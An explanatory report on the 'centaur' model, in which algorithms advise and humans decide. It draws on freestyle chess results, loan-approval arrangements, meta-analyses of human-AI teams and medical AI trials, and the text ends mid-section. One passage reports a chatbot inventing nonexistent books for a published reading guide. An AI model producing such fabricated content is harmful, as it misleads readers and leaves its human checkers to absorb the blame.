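# The centaur model: when algorithms should assist human decision makers, and where human judgement must be kept

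## What does it mean for an algorithm to assist a decision rather than make it?

In the centaur model, an algorithm gives advice or does part of the work, and a person makes the final decision. An algorithm here is any procedure, now nearly always a computer program, that turns information about a case into a prediction, score or recommendation. Examples of the model include a radiologist who reads a scan with image-recognition software, a judge who looks at a computed risk score before setting bail, and a bank officer who sees a credit score before granting a loan. The alternative is to let the program decide by itself, which is usually cheaper and for some decisions more accurate.

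The centaur model is named after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth, and the name became popular through chess. Advocates of the model still cite chess first. It is also a well-documented case in which humans working with machines outperformed machines alone, then lost that advantage.

### Centaurs in chess

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world chess champion Garry Kasparov tried playing with a computer's help. He played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each man had a PC beside him running the chess program of his choice. Kasparov, who described the experiment in a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, called it Advanced Chess. The programs caught tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on planning. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With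 computers they drew 3–3, which Kasparov attributed to the machine cancelling his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to prove much, and because both men had a computer, the match couldn't show whether a person with a program plays better than the program alone.

"Freestyle" tournaments did test that. In 2005 the chess server Playchess.com opened an event to any combination of people and machines; players came to call the mixed teams centaurs. The favourites included Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, but both Hydra machines went out before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). One program running without human help did get through, but a grandmaster with a lesser machine then outclassed it (ChessBase, *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*). The winning team, ZackS, consisted of two amateurs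 from New England with three computers, though many people had assumed it included a grandmaster. *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton's own account of the event, gives Zackary Stephen's rating as 1381, roughly that of a modest club player.

Kasparov concluded from this that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone" and also to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. This remark made centaurs famous outside chess, but it rests on one tournament. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* records that a team from the United Arab Emirates running on Hydra's hardware won the next event in the series, so raw machine strength still mattered.

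This story mixes up two claims. *Augmentation* means that the person with the algorithm does better than the person alone. *Synergy*, which some researchers call complementarity, means that the two together do better than either alone. If H, A and T are the average scores of the human, the algorithm and the team, augmentation is T > H and synergy is T > max(H, A). *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) defines synergy this way for chess, as an expected result better than that of any team member playing alone. Suppose a loan officer judges 70 percent of applications correctly, a program 80 percent, and the two together 75 percent. This is augmentation without synergy, and on accuracy alone the bank should use the program without the officer. Almost anyone who plays chess with a modern engine benefits from augmentation, but Kasparov's remark was about synergy.

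The evidence of synergy in chess from 2005 to 2008 is good, though less clear-cut than the popular story suggests. Shoresh and Loewenstein note that a centaur team consistently won the eight freestyle tournaments held in those years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the chess statistician Kenneth Regan compared the quality of moves in 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers playing alone in the same period, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, as the judge. When he ranked the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choices, freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by average size of error, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. Regan had redone the study with Stockfish because his earlier judge, Rybka 3, was closely related to programs that many of the teams had used, which might have biased the results in their favour.

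In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), Tyler Cowen, an economist who follows chess, listed ways a person could improve on a program playing alone. The person could notice where two programs disagreed and have both search deeper there, manage the clock, steer the search away from hopeless lines, or prepare an opening trap for a program whose usual play was known. All of this takes time, so the benefit depended on the time limit. Citing a discussion among specialists on an online forum, Cowen reported that in about 2008 the best teams of humans and programs still beat programs alone at ninety minutes a game, but that this might no longer hold by 2013 or 2014. Some of the specialists thought that humans still helped at one move a day.

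Results from the following years put the turning point a little later. In a 2014 tournament with thirty entrants and a time limit of about ninety minutes, centaurs led unaided engines by 53.5 points to 42.5 after 18 of the 29 rounds, according to the organiser's report, *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). They had won 24 of those games, lost 13 and drawn 59. Twenty of the wins came with White, and the centaurs scored slightly below half with Black. Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing from it. By 2017 the people had stopped making a visible difference. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias, one of the competitors, recalculated the standings late in that event and had the engine Zor on 11.5 points from 20 games and the best centaurs on 11, a gap too small to show that engines were beating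 the teams. The leaders had drawn between 85 and 90 percent of their games.

Human players could improve on chess engines for longest in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) older games that he won by finding moves deeper than the engines could search. He says that engines built on neural networks removed most such chances within two years. He took the title with two wins, one of which came from a clerical error, and strong events were ending with every game drawn. Cowen reported in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) that software now even chooses which program to trust in a given position.

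Kasparov's emphasis on process has held up better than his claim about strong computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed 112 players through ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. In ordinary games, a rating one standard deviation higher (about 183 points) raised a player's chance of winning by roughly 22 percentage points. In centaur games, rating made almost no difference. A separate skill, measured by past results in games with machines, did affect performance, and it was unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess strength. But every player in the centaur games had an engine, so the study doesn't show whether the teams would have beaten an engine alone.

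Shoresh and Loewenstein's own experiments suggest why the edge faded. They paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between them. With partners of nearly equal strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a common opponent (counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half) and Leela alone 0.35. The team scored between 0.48 and 0.50 when the manager was a strong chess engine, and 0.54 when the manager had learned from results which partner's move to choose in which kind of position. As the researchers used stronger versions of Leela, the gain shrank and then disappeared. Yet an idealised manager, which could simulate how the game would continue against that particular opponent, still produced a gain in very unequal teams, so Maia was still proposing some helpful moves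 that the realistic managers could not identify.

It is unclear how much of this applies to banks and hospitals. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and both partners see the whole board. A loan officer may know something about an applicant that is missing from the program's data, and so can add value in a way that a chess player can't. But the officer may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and may never learn this for applicants who were refused. Settling the question requires experiments on teams of people and algorithms outside chess.

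### One loan application, four arrangements

"The algorithm assists" can describe quite different arrangements. Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank has a program that estimates how likely she is to repay.

The bank can use the program for *advice*, which is the simplest form of the centaur model. The officer sees the estimate, perhaps with a recommendation to refuse, reads the file and decides. The applicant has no answer until the officer acts.

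It can give the officer a *veto*, which means the program's refusal takes effect at the end of the day unless the officer stops it. On paper the officer still has the final say, as with advice. But when the officer is busy, tired or away, the program's answer stands, whereas under advice nothing happens.

Or the bank can let the program decide and have a person hear *appeals*. The refusal goes out at once, and an officer reviews the case only if the applicant complains. This puts the burden of starting a review on her. It also means that appeals can catch only wrongful refusals, because people who were wrongly given loans won't complain. The bank learns of those mistakes when the payments stop.

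Finally, under *full automation*, the program's answer is the bank's decision. People chose the program, its data and the cut-off score, but no one looks at this woman's case.

Writers often mean different things when they say a person is "in the loop". *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) uses the phrase for any system in which a machine does the initial sorting of cases and a human has some meaningful influence over the outcome of individual cases. Advice, veto and appeal could all qualify. Programmers who build a scoring model would not, because they do not handle individual cases. According to the article, other authors reserve the phrase for systems that run by themselves but let a human override obvious errors, while some extend it to include designers.

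The phrase "on the loop" usually describes a person who supervises a system that acts without waiting for approval, and who can step in to prevent an action. When it is contrasted with "in the loop", the latter means that nothing happens until the person acts. The loan officer with advice is in the loop and the officer with a veto is on it. An officer who hears appeals fits neither description well, since the decision has already taken effect.

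An *override* is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. When the algorithm only advises, the officer overrides it by lending to someone it would refuse or refusing someone it would accept. When the algorithm answers automatically and the officer has a veto, the officer overrides it by stopping that answer. An override can correct the algorithm's mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

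### Who actually decides?

A person can have formal authority over a decision without their judgement settling the outcome. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues separate two questions that people tend to confuse, whether a human really influences a case and whether one appears to from the outside. Combining the answers gives four possibilities, illustrated here with the loan example.

| | A person influences the outcome | No person influences the outcome |
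|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | *Manifest humanity*: an officer reads the file and decides | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: an officer delivers the refusal and cannot change it |
| **No person appears to be involved** | *Faux automation*: staff behind the scenes make the "instant" online decision | *Full automation*: the bank issues an openly automatic decision |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that keeps the look or sound of an older device, like the shutter click on a phone camera. The article's human equivalent is a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who turns a driver away because the insurance card is digital and not on paper. The driver sees a person and starts to argue or plead, but the clerk has no power to make an exception. The article's example of faux automation is a group of small food-delivery robots on the Berkeley campus that seemed to steer themselves, while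 workers in Colombia sent them directions every five to ten seconds.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think such mismatches do harm in two ways. People who misunderstand what they are dealing with lose a fair chance to contest the result, and the public can't sensibly debate whether to automate a type of decision if it can't tell which decisions a machine already makes. They admit that their table is a simplification, because influence and appearance both come in degrees.

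In a centaur system, the human's influence over decisions is a matter of degree. A clerk may have no authority at all, while a loan officer may have full authority and still change nothing. Suppose the program ranks the day's 300 applications and the officer has time to read 40. The officer decides those 40, but the ranking determines the outcome of the other 260, even if the officer signs them. Or suppose the form arrives with "refuse" already filled in, and any other answer requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval. The officer is free to choose another answer, but on a busy afternoon the extra work means this will seldom happen. Whether the law counts a signature given under such conditions as a human decision is a separate question.

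One test of a person's actual influence is how many outcomes would differ without them. Overrides show that the officer changed something, but a long run of agreement is ambiguous, because an officer who carefully checks every file and finds the program right each time leaves the same record as one who clicks "accept" without reading. To tell them apart, the bank would have to include some files where the program's answer is plainly wrong and see whether the officer catches the errors.

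An officer who lets those through may be showing *automation bias*, which means following an algorithm's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the program has recorded the applicant's income as zero, and the officer refuses her even though her payslips are in the file. Overrating an algorithm is a different mistake, which people can make even when they have no such evidence to hand. Nickel's report on the 2014 chess tournament describes a player, Erdogan Günes, who missed a winning check because several engines rated the position after it as a draw. Nickel thought that Günes had trusted the engines too much. He may have, but the evidence against them was hard to find. To see the win, he had to look past a rook sacrifice that paid off only about ten moves later. Günes spent three and a half minutes on the move, and in a later test one of the leading engines needed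 80 minutes to show the first faint sign of the win.

*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite fault, is rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Establishing it takes a record of many cases, showing that the program does better than the officer and that the officer keeps disregarding it. A single override isn't enough, even if it turns out badly, because the officer may have had a good reason and bad luck. Both faults can occur in the same office, and even in the same person. A bank that reduces one by telling its staff to trust the program more, or less, should expect some increase in the other.

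### Two other meanings of "centaur"

Some authors use "centaur" for a system that needs no person at the moment of decision. In *Effective Generative AI*, Saghafian and Idan (2024) compare the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement to a business partnership, in which two separate parties may or may not listen to each other, and a centaur to a merger. In their centaur, the algorithm learns from data about human intuition, and people's contributions change the model's internal weights, the numbers that determine its output. Their main example is adjusting a language model according to people's ratings of its answers. They exclude models trained only on written-out human reasoning, because they define intuition as unconscious and drawn from experience that people struggle to put into words.

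Saghafian and Idan expect models that incorporate human intuition to reduce algorithm aversion, because their recommendations come closer to how people think. They cite work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients in which a model of this type outperformed both the plain algorithm and the medical experts. This may well be a good way to build an algorithm, but it does not settle who should decide. A bank could train a program on the hunches of its best loan officers and then let it make decisions without them. Saghafian and Idan could still call the result a centaur, but in the sense that comes from chess it would be full automation. The rest of this report uses the chess sense, in which a centaur is a person who works with an algorithm and keeps the final say.

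Cory Doctorow's objection to the optimistic view of algorithmic assistance concerns working conditions more than the quality of decisions. *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (Doctorow, 2025) defines a centaur as a person assisted by a machine, and a *reverse centaur* as a machine that uses a person as its assistant. Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* reports one of his examples, an Amazon driver who works under AI cameras and is in effect a peripheral to the van.

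His main example is closer to decision making. In 2025 the publisher Hearst put out a summer reading guide that recommended books a chatbot had invented. One freelance writer had produced nearly all of a 64-page supplement. A journalist who had once compiled similar lists remembered working in a team of three interns, supervised by an experienced editor and supported by a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that the freelancer's real job was to be the human in the loop for a machine, on a schedule that ruled out doing it well, and to take the blame when it failed. He calls this last role an "accountability sink", a term he borrows from Dan Davies. He concedes that nobody knows whether the employer told the writer to use AI, but infers from the workload that it did.

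Doctorow compares this with his own practice. He once wanted to quote a remark from a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he ran thirty hours of audio through a transcription program, searched the text and checked the quotation against the recording. He chose the tool, decided what to use it for and had time to verify the result. Doctorow thinks having that choice makes someone a centaur, but he accepts that people who are free to choose may choose badly, so being a centaur doesn't guarantee accuracy. By his definition, whether a bank officer with the formal right to override a program is a centaur could depend on how many files the bank expects the officer to process in a day.

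## Do people with algorithms decide better than either alone?

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists compared experts with simple formulas long before centaur chess existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same outcome, such as whether a student would do well in training, a parolee would reoffend or a psychiatric patient would recover. The formulas, which combined a few facts about each case in a fixed way, did as well as the experts or better in nearly every study.

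Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed in 1979 that the formula doesn't even have to be a particularly good one. A statistician would normally choose the weight of each fact by fitting the formula to past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes put the facts on a common scale and gave them all equal weight, and the result still predicted better than the experts. For a bank, such a formula might be

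score = income + years in the job − missed payments,

with each quantity measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. Dawes thought that people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction they point, but bad at combining them consistently. So people still contributed something, because somebody had to pick income and missed payments and leave out the applicant's handwriting.

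The standard summary of this research is *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), in which William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing experts with formulas at predicting health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* cautions that most of the fields in which algorithms have outperformed people involve regular decisions, a fairly constant environment and plenty of data.

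The evidence above compares people with formulas, but it doesn't show what happens when people can see a formula's answer and change it. Behavioral Scientist describes an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey that tested this. Participants predicted how students would rank in their class, and some could move an algorithm's prediction up or down by a few percentage points. Those who adjusted the prediction did better than people who relied on their own judgement, but worse than the algorithm alone. Much of the later research has found the same pattern of augmentation without synergy.

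### The 2024 meta-analysis

For their meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone statistically pooled the results of experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126, and kept 74. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, since many experiments tried several conditions. The tasks included spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients, according to MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which makes those systems centaurs in the chess sense.

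Some experiments counted correct answers, while others measured the size of errors or graded the quality of a text. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used an effect size called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for small samples, it is

*g* = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation expresses how much scores vary from one participant to the next. Suppose that the accuracy of loan officers varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A *g* of −0.23 then means that the team decides correctly 2.3 percentage points less often than whatever it is up against. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

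| Comparisons included | Number | Team against people alone | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| Making a decision | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 |

(Where people were better alone, the last two columns measure the same thing. They differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models.)

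The average team therefore beat people working alone by a fair margin but did slightly worse than the better of its two members. The 95 percent interval for that shortfall is −0.39 to −0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Teams did worse than their better member when they chose between options or estimated a number. They seemed to do better than that member when they wrote or drew something, but with only 34 comparisons the gain could be zero. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task is stronger than the evidence for this gain.

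The team's performance depended most on whether the people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that varied the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

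Teams outperformed AI alone by 0.30, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero, so removing the people from all of these systems would not have improved results on average. Choosing the stronger partner for each task would have improved them, and in 121 of the 370 comparisons that was the person. A bank can only make this choice if it knows its *human baseline*, meaning how well its officers decide without the program. The researchers also identified the stronger partner after the results were in, which a bank cannot do.

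The average also doesn't reliably predict how any particular system will perform. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44 percent. The researchers estimate that sampling error accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in synergy, and they could explain only some of the rest. Whether the AI displayed its confidence or explained its answer made no detectable difference to the average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found tentative signs of higher synergy when participants were told after each case whether they had been right. Most participants never received this feedback.

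An average score also treats all errors alike. A hospital may reasonably accept a slightly lower average score if its doctors catch the rare mistakes that kill people. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point, but their data can't show whether people catch those mistakes.

### Has better AI changed the result?

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly predate the wide use of chatbots. The average team fell short of the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.56 in papers from 2020 and by 0.47 in those from 2021, then roughly matched it in 2022 and 2023. This apparent improvement may be due more to weaker AI programs than to better teamwork, because teams in the later papers beat the AI alone by a wide margin and those in the earlier papers did not.

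In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second synthesis in *AutoAnalysis*, restricted to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier study. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.61), but they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Excluding outlying experiments reduced that loss to 0.20.

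Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how well the AI did by itself, so the figure for synergy comes from about an eighth of them, which may not be typical of the rest. Most experimenters tested whether AI helps people without checking whether people improve on the AI's own results. Organisations may well make the same omission. In MIT Sloan's press release, Vaccaro suggests that many overestimate how well their current systems work.

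AI agents did nearly all the work for the new synthesis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers. It also checked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and want larger independent audits. The limits of the underlying studies are probably a bigger concern. Smaller experiments reported bigger benefits over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. Because the synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of its experiments must also have used models weaker than the current ones.

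Stronger models should make augmentation easier and synergy harder. Teams have tended to gain on tasks that people do better than the AI and to lose on tasks that the AI does better, and each improvement in the AI moves some tasks from the first group to the second.

### Doctors working with AI

Medicine has the most experiments with trained professionals. The broadest pooled analysis is a 2025 review by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than the reviewers had expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed the case to the other.

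Reviews confined to language models have less evidence to draw on. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. Only two of them allowed a pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy, and its interval ran from a risk ratio of 0.08 to one of 32.74, too wide to show whether doctors were right more often with AI or without it. Another two studies, which scored diagnosis and treatment together, showed a gain of about 5 percentage points with AI. In studies that also tested AI alone, the doctors with AI did not always beat it.

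In some medical writing, people and AI together clearly do better than either alone. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a small study at one hospital, had thirty healthcare professionals rate the medical validity of explanations of end-of-life care in the intensive care unit. It estimates that 85 percent of AI drafts revised by physicians would score at least 4, compared with 65 percent of explanations by physicians alone and 53 percent by AI alone. This fits the better results for creating content in the 2024 meta-analysis, but the study rated explanations of decisions, not the decisions themselves.

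In one trial of diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, did no better than doctors without it, and worse than GPT-4 alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, suspected that the problem was how doctors used the model. For their own randomised trial, they instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then set out where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each proposed diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.

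Seventy American doctors took part, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they gave possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The researchers assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis before forming their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources, and then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

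| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI clearly beat conventional resources, but there was no separate group without AI. The 75 percent appears to be the score of the 43 doctors before they saw the AI's analysis, since the number of cases is the same (146). The rise to 82 percent therefore came from the same doctors changing their answers, while the 85 percent comes from different people.

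Neither the difference between the two workflows nor the difference between the teams and the AI alone was statistically significant. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference between the workflows, so it could easily have missed a 3-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 points higher than those who saw it second.

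The benefit came largely from preventing very poor answers. Among the doctors who answered first, the AI raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. However, the AI's second opinion was apparently influenced by what these doctors had typed. In a sample of their cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first.

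The trial is good evidence that a well-designed system helps doctors with written cases. It gives no evidence that adding a doctor improves on the AI alone, but it doesn't show that the doctor makes the results worse either, because a true difference of a few points in either direction would fit the data.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla think AI will soon provide better medical care alone than with a doctor. Their essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which the medical journal JAMA published in August 2026, is the strongest current case for replacing doctors with AI. It covers five "cognitive" tasks: getting information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows the guidelines and managing chronic disease.

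They argue that AI already matches or outperforms doctors at these tasks, and that the gap will widen as AI improves and doctors who depend on it lose their skills. They add that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so doctors who check its work are likely to introduce more errors than they remove. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

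Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the evidence behind the first claim:

- Physicians compared Google's AMIE system with doctors in 159 simulated consultations. They approved of how it drew out the patient's complaint in 97 percent of ratings, and of how the doctors did so in 50 percent.
- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex real cases. Twenty internists managed 16 percent on a subset of 302.
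- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors did, although the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a 2023 trial with diabetes patients, those whose insulin a voice-based AI adjusted reached their best dose in a median of 15 days. Under standard care it took more than 56.

The insulin trial is the most persuasive of these because it involved real patients and measured an outcome that matters to them. The Microsoft comparison is the weakest, since few doctors would take on a baffling case without looking anything up. But all four compare AI with doctors working without it, so they support the claim that AI is becoming the stronger partner but don't show what happens when a doctor works with it.

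The essay bases that second claim on pooled research, mainly the 2024 meta-analysis and the review of 52 clinical studies. The meta-analysis supports the claim on average, since adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where AI was stronger. But only about 20 of its 106 experiments were medical, and few of its systems resembled a current language model. The trial by Everett and colleagues is closer to what the essay describes, and there the doctors' effect on the AI's score was too small to distinguish from zero. Medical Economics also claims that in chess, AI alone had surpassed the best human–AI teams by 2017, but that year's freestyle standings were too close to show this.

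Three of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which sells AI-based primary care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, points out that Emanuel, a bioethicist, is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests are a reason to look closely at which studies they chose, though they don't make the argument wrong.

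The professional bodies on the other side also have an interest, since their members' work is at stake. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should be limited to a supporting role and not replace physicians' decisions. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence". In the week the essay appeared, the association released a framework that keeps doctors central to patient care, and its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. He may be right, but this hardly answers the essay, which is about whether the diagnosis is correct. Whyte also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and many people might if it gave them a better chance of survival.

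A better reply is about how the systems were tested. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists recent comparisons of doctors and AI and observes that most use simulated or neatly structured cases, which cannot establish that a system is safe or effective in real care. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence has this weakness. It matters because whoever writes up a case has already done part of the doctor's job, by deciding what was worth asking and which of the patient's remarks to believe. A doctor in the room may notice that the patient is frightened of her husband or has plainly not been taking her pills, but the AI gets that information only if someone types it in. AMIE questioned its simulated patients itself, which answers part of the objection, although an actor with a script is more consistent than most patients.

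Doctors can also help when a patient differs from those an algorithm was trained on. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, describe image classifiers, trained on patients of mixed ages, that failed badly on children's wrists because growing bones look different. A doctor who knows that the patient is nine can help here, provided that he or she recognises the situation and overrides the program. Their argument that a model trained on a population can't provide certainty about an individual is a weaker reason to keep doctors, who can't provide certainty either. The comparison that matters is who makes fewer mistakes. Toma and Yusupov also note that some recent studies found doctors equal to AI or better, including on cases with atypical features.

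Some physicians agreed with more of the essay. Vinay Prasad, who wrote that he hadn't seen doctors so angry in years, called its central claim "absolutely possible" and was surprised that anyone would disagree. Sumant Ranji urged caution, citing medicine's long experience with quality improvement. A better diagnosis certainly doesn't guarantee a healthier patient, and research has done little to show when one leads to the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a survey of 140 studies, found that most studies reported benefits from teams but usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

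A trial that assigned real patients to a doctor, an AI or both, and then tracked their health, would do more to settle the dispute than further studies of written cases. The AI-only group would be difficult to include because, according to Medical Economics, liability, regulation and payment rules limit how far anyone can test AI in live care without a doctor.

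## Under what conditions does the pair beat both its members?

Human-AI teams usually score below their better member, but a large minority have beaten both members. These teams differ from the rest mostly in how they handle disagreement between the person and the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* using only a count of who was right in each case.

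### Counting who was right

For a decision with two possible answers, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, Campagner and colleagues record in order whether the person was right before seeing the AI's advice, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. They write 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a 101 case, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer. In a 010 case, the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person did not follow its advice. There are eight patterns, and P(101) is the share of all cases that follow the pattern 101.

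The final decision is right in the patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111. The AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111, and the person in 100, 101, 110 and 111. Subtracting, and cancelling whatever appears on both sides, gives

final − AI = P(101) − P(010) + P(001) − P(110)

final − person = P(011) − P(100) + P(001) − P(110)

Synergy means that both lines are above zero, which happens exactly when P(101) − P(010) and P(011) − P(100) are both greater than P(110) − P(001).

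In patterns 110 and 001, the person and the AI gave the same answer and the final decision was different. If the team never changes an agreed answer, both patterns have probability zero, and the condition becomes P(101) > P(010) and P(011) > P(100). This means the person must be right in more than half of the disagreements where the team sides with the person, and the AI must be right in more than half of those where it sides with the AI.

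If the AI is more accurate than the human, a pair that beats the AI also beats the human. A bank whose program outperforms its officers therefore only needs to check whether more than half of the officers' overrides are correct.

Beating both members is hard because a person can accept most of the program's good advice, reject most of its bad advice, and still do worse than the program alone. Suppose a loan officer and a program disagree about 120 applications. The program is right about 100 of them, and the officer accepts its answer on 60 and overrides it on 40. The officer is right about the other 20 and overrides the program on 15. In total, 40 of the 55 overrides are mistakes, and the bank would have made 25 more correct decisions by using the program alone.

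### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven datasets on clinicians. In each, the clinicians gave a diagnosis unaided, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the ECG study, 21 medical professionals from the University Hospital of Siena classified heartbeat patterns with a simulated AI. In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists used a real AI to diagnose lesions in 504 video clips.

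| Person, AI, final | What happened | ECG | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | All wrong | 168 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Person and AI wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person rejected correct advice | 102 | 251 |
| 011 | AI corrected the person | 71 | 827 |
| 100 | Person gave up a right answer | 12 | 540 |
| 101 | Person rescued the decision from an AI error | 71 | 954 |
| 110 | Person and AI right, final decision wrong | 0 | 173 |
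| 111 | All right | 415 | 6,464 |

In the ECG study, the team made 30 fewer correct decisions out of 840 than the AI alone (71 − 102 + 1 − 0 = −30), but 60 more than the unaided professionals (71 − 12 + 1 − 0 = 60). The professionals were right 59 percent of the time alone, the AI 70 percent and the team 66 percent, which is augmentation without synergy.

The same sums for the colorectal study give 954 − 251 + 245 − 173 = 775 against the AI and 827 − 540 + 245 − 173 = 359 against the unaided endoscopists. Both totals are positive, so there was synergy.

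Across all seven studies, three teams achieved synergy:

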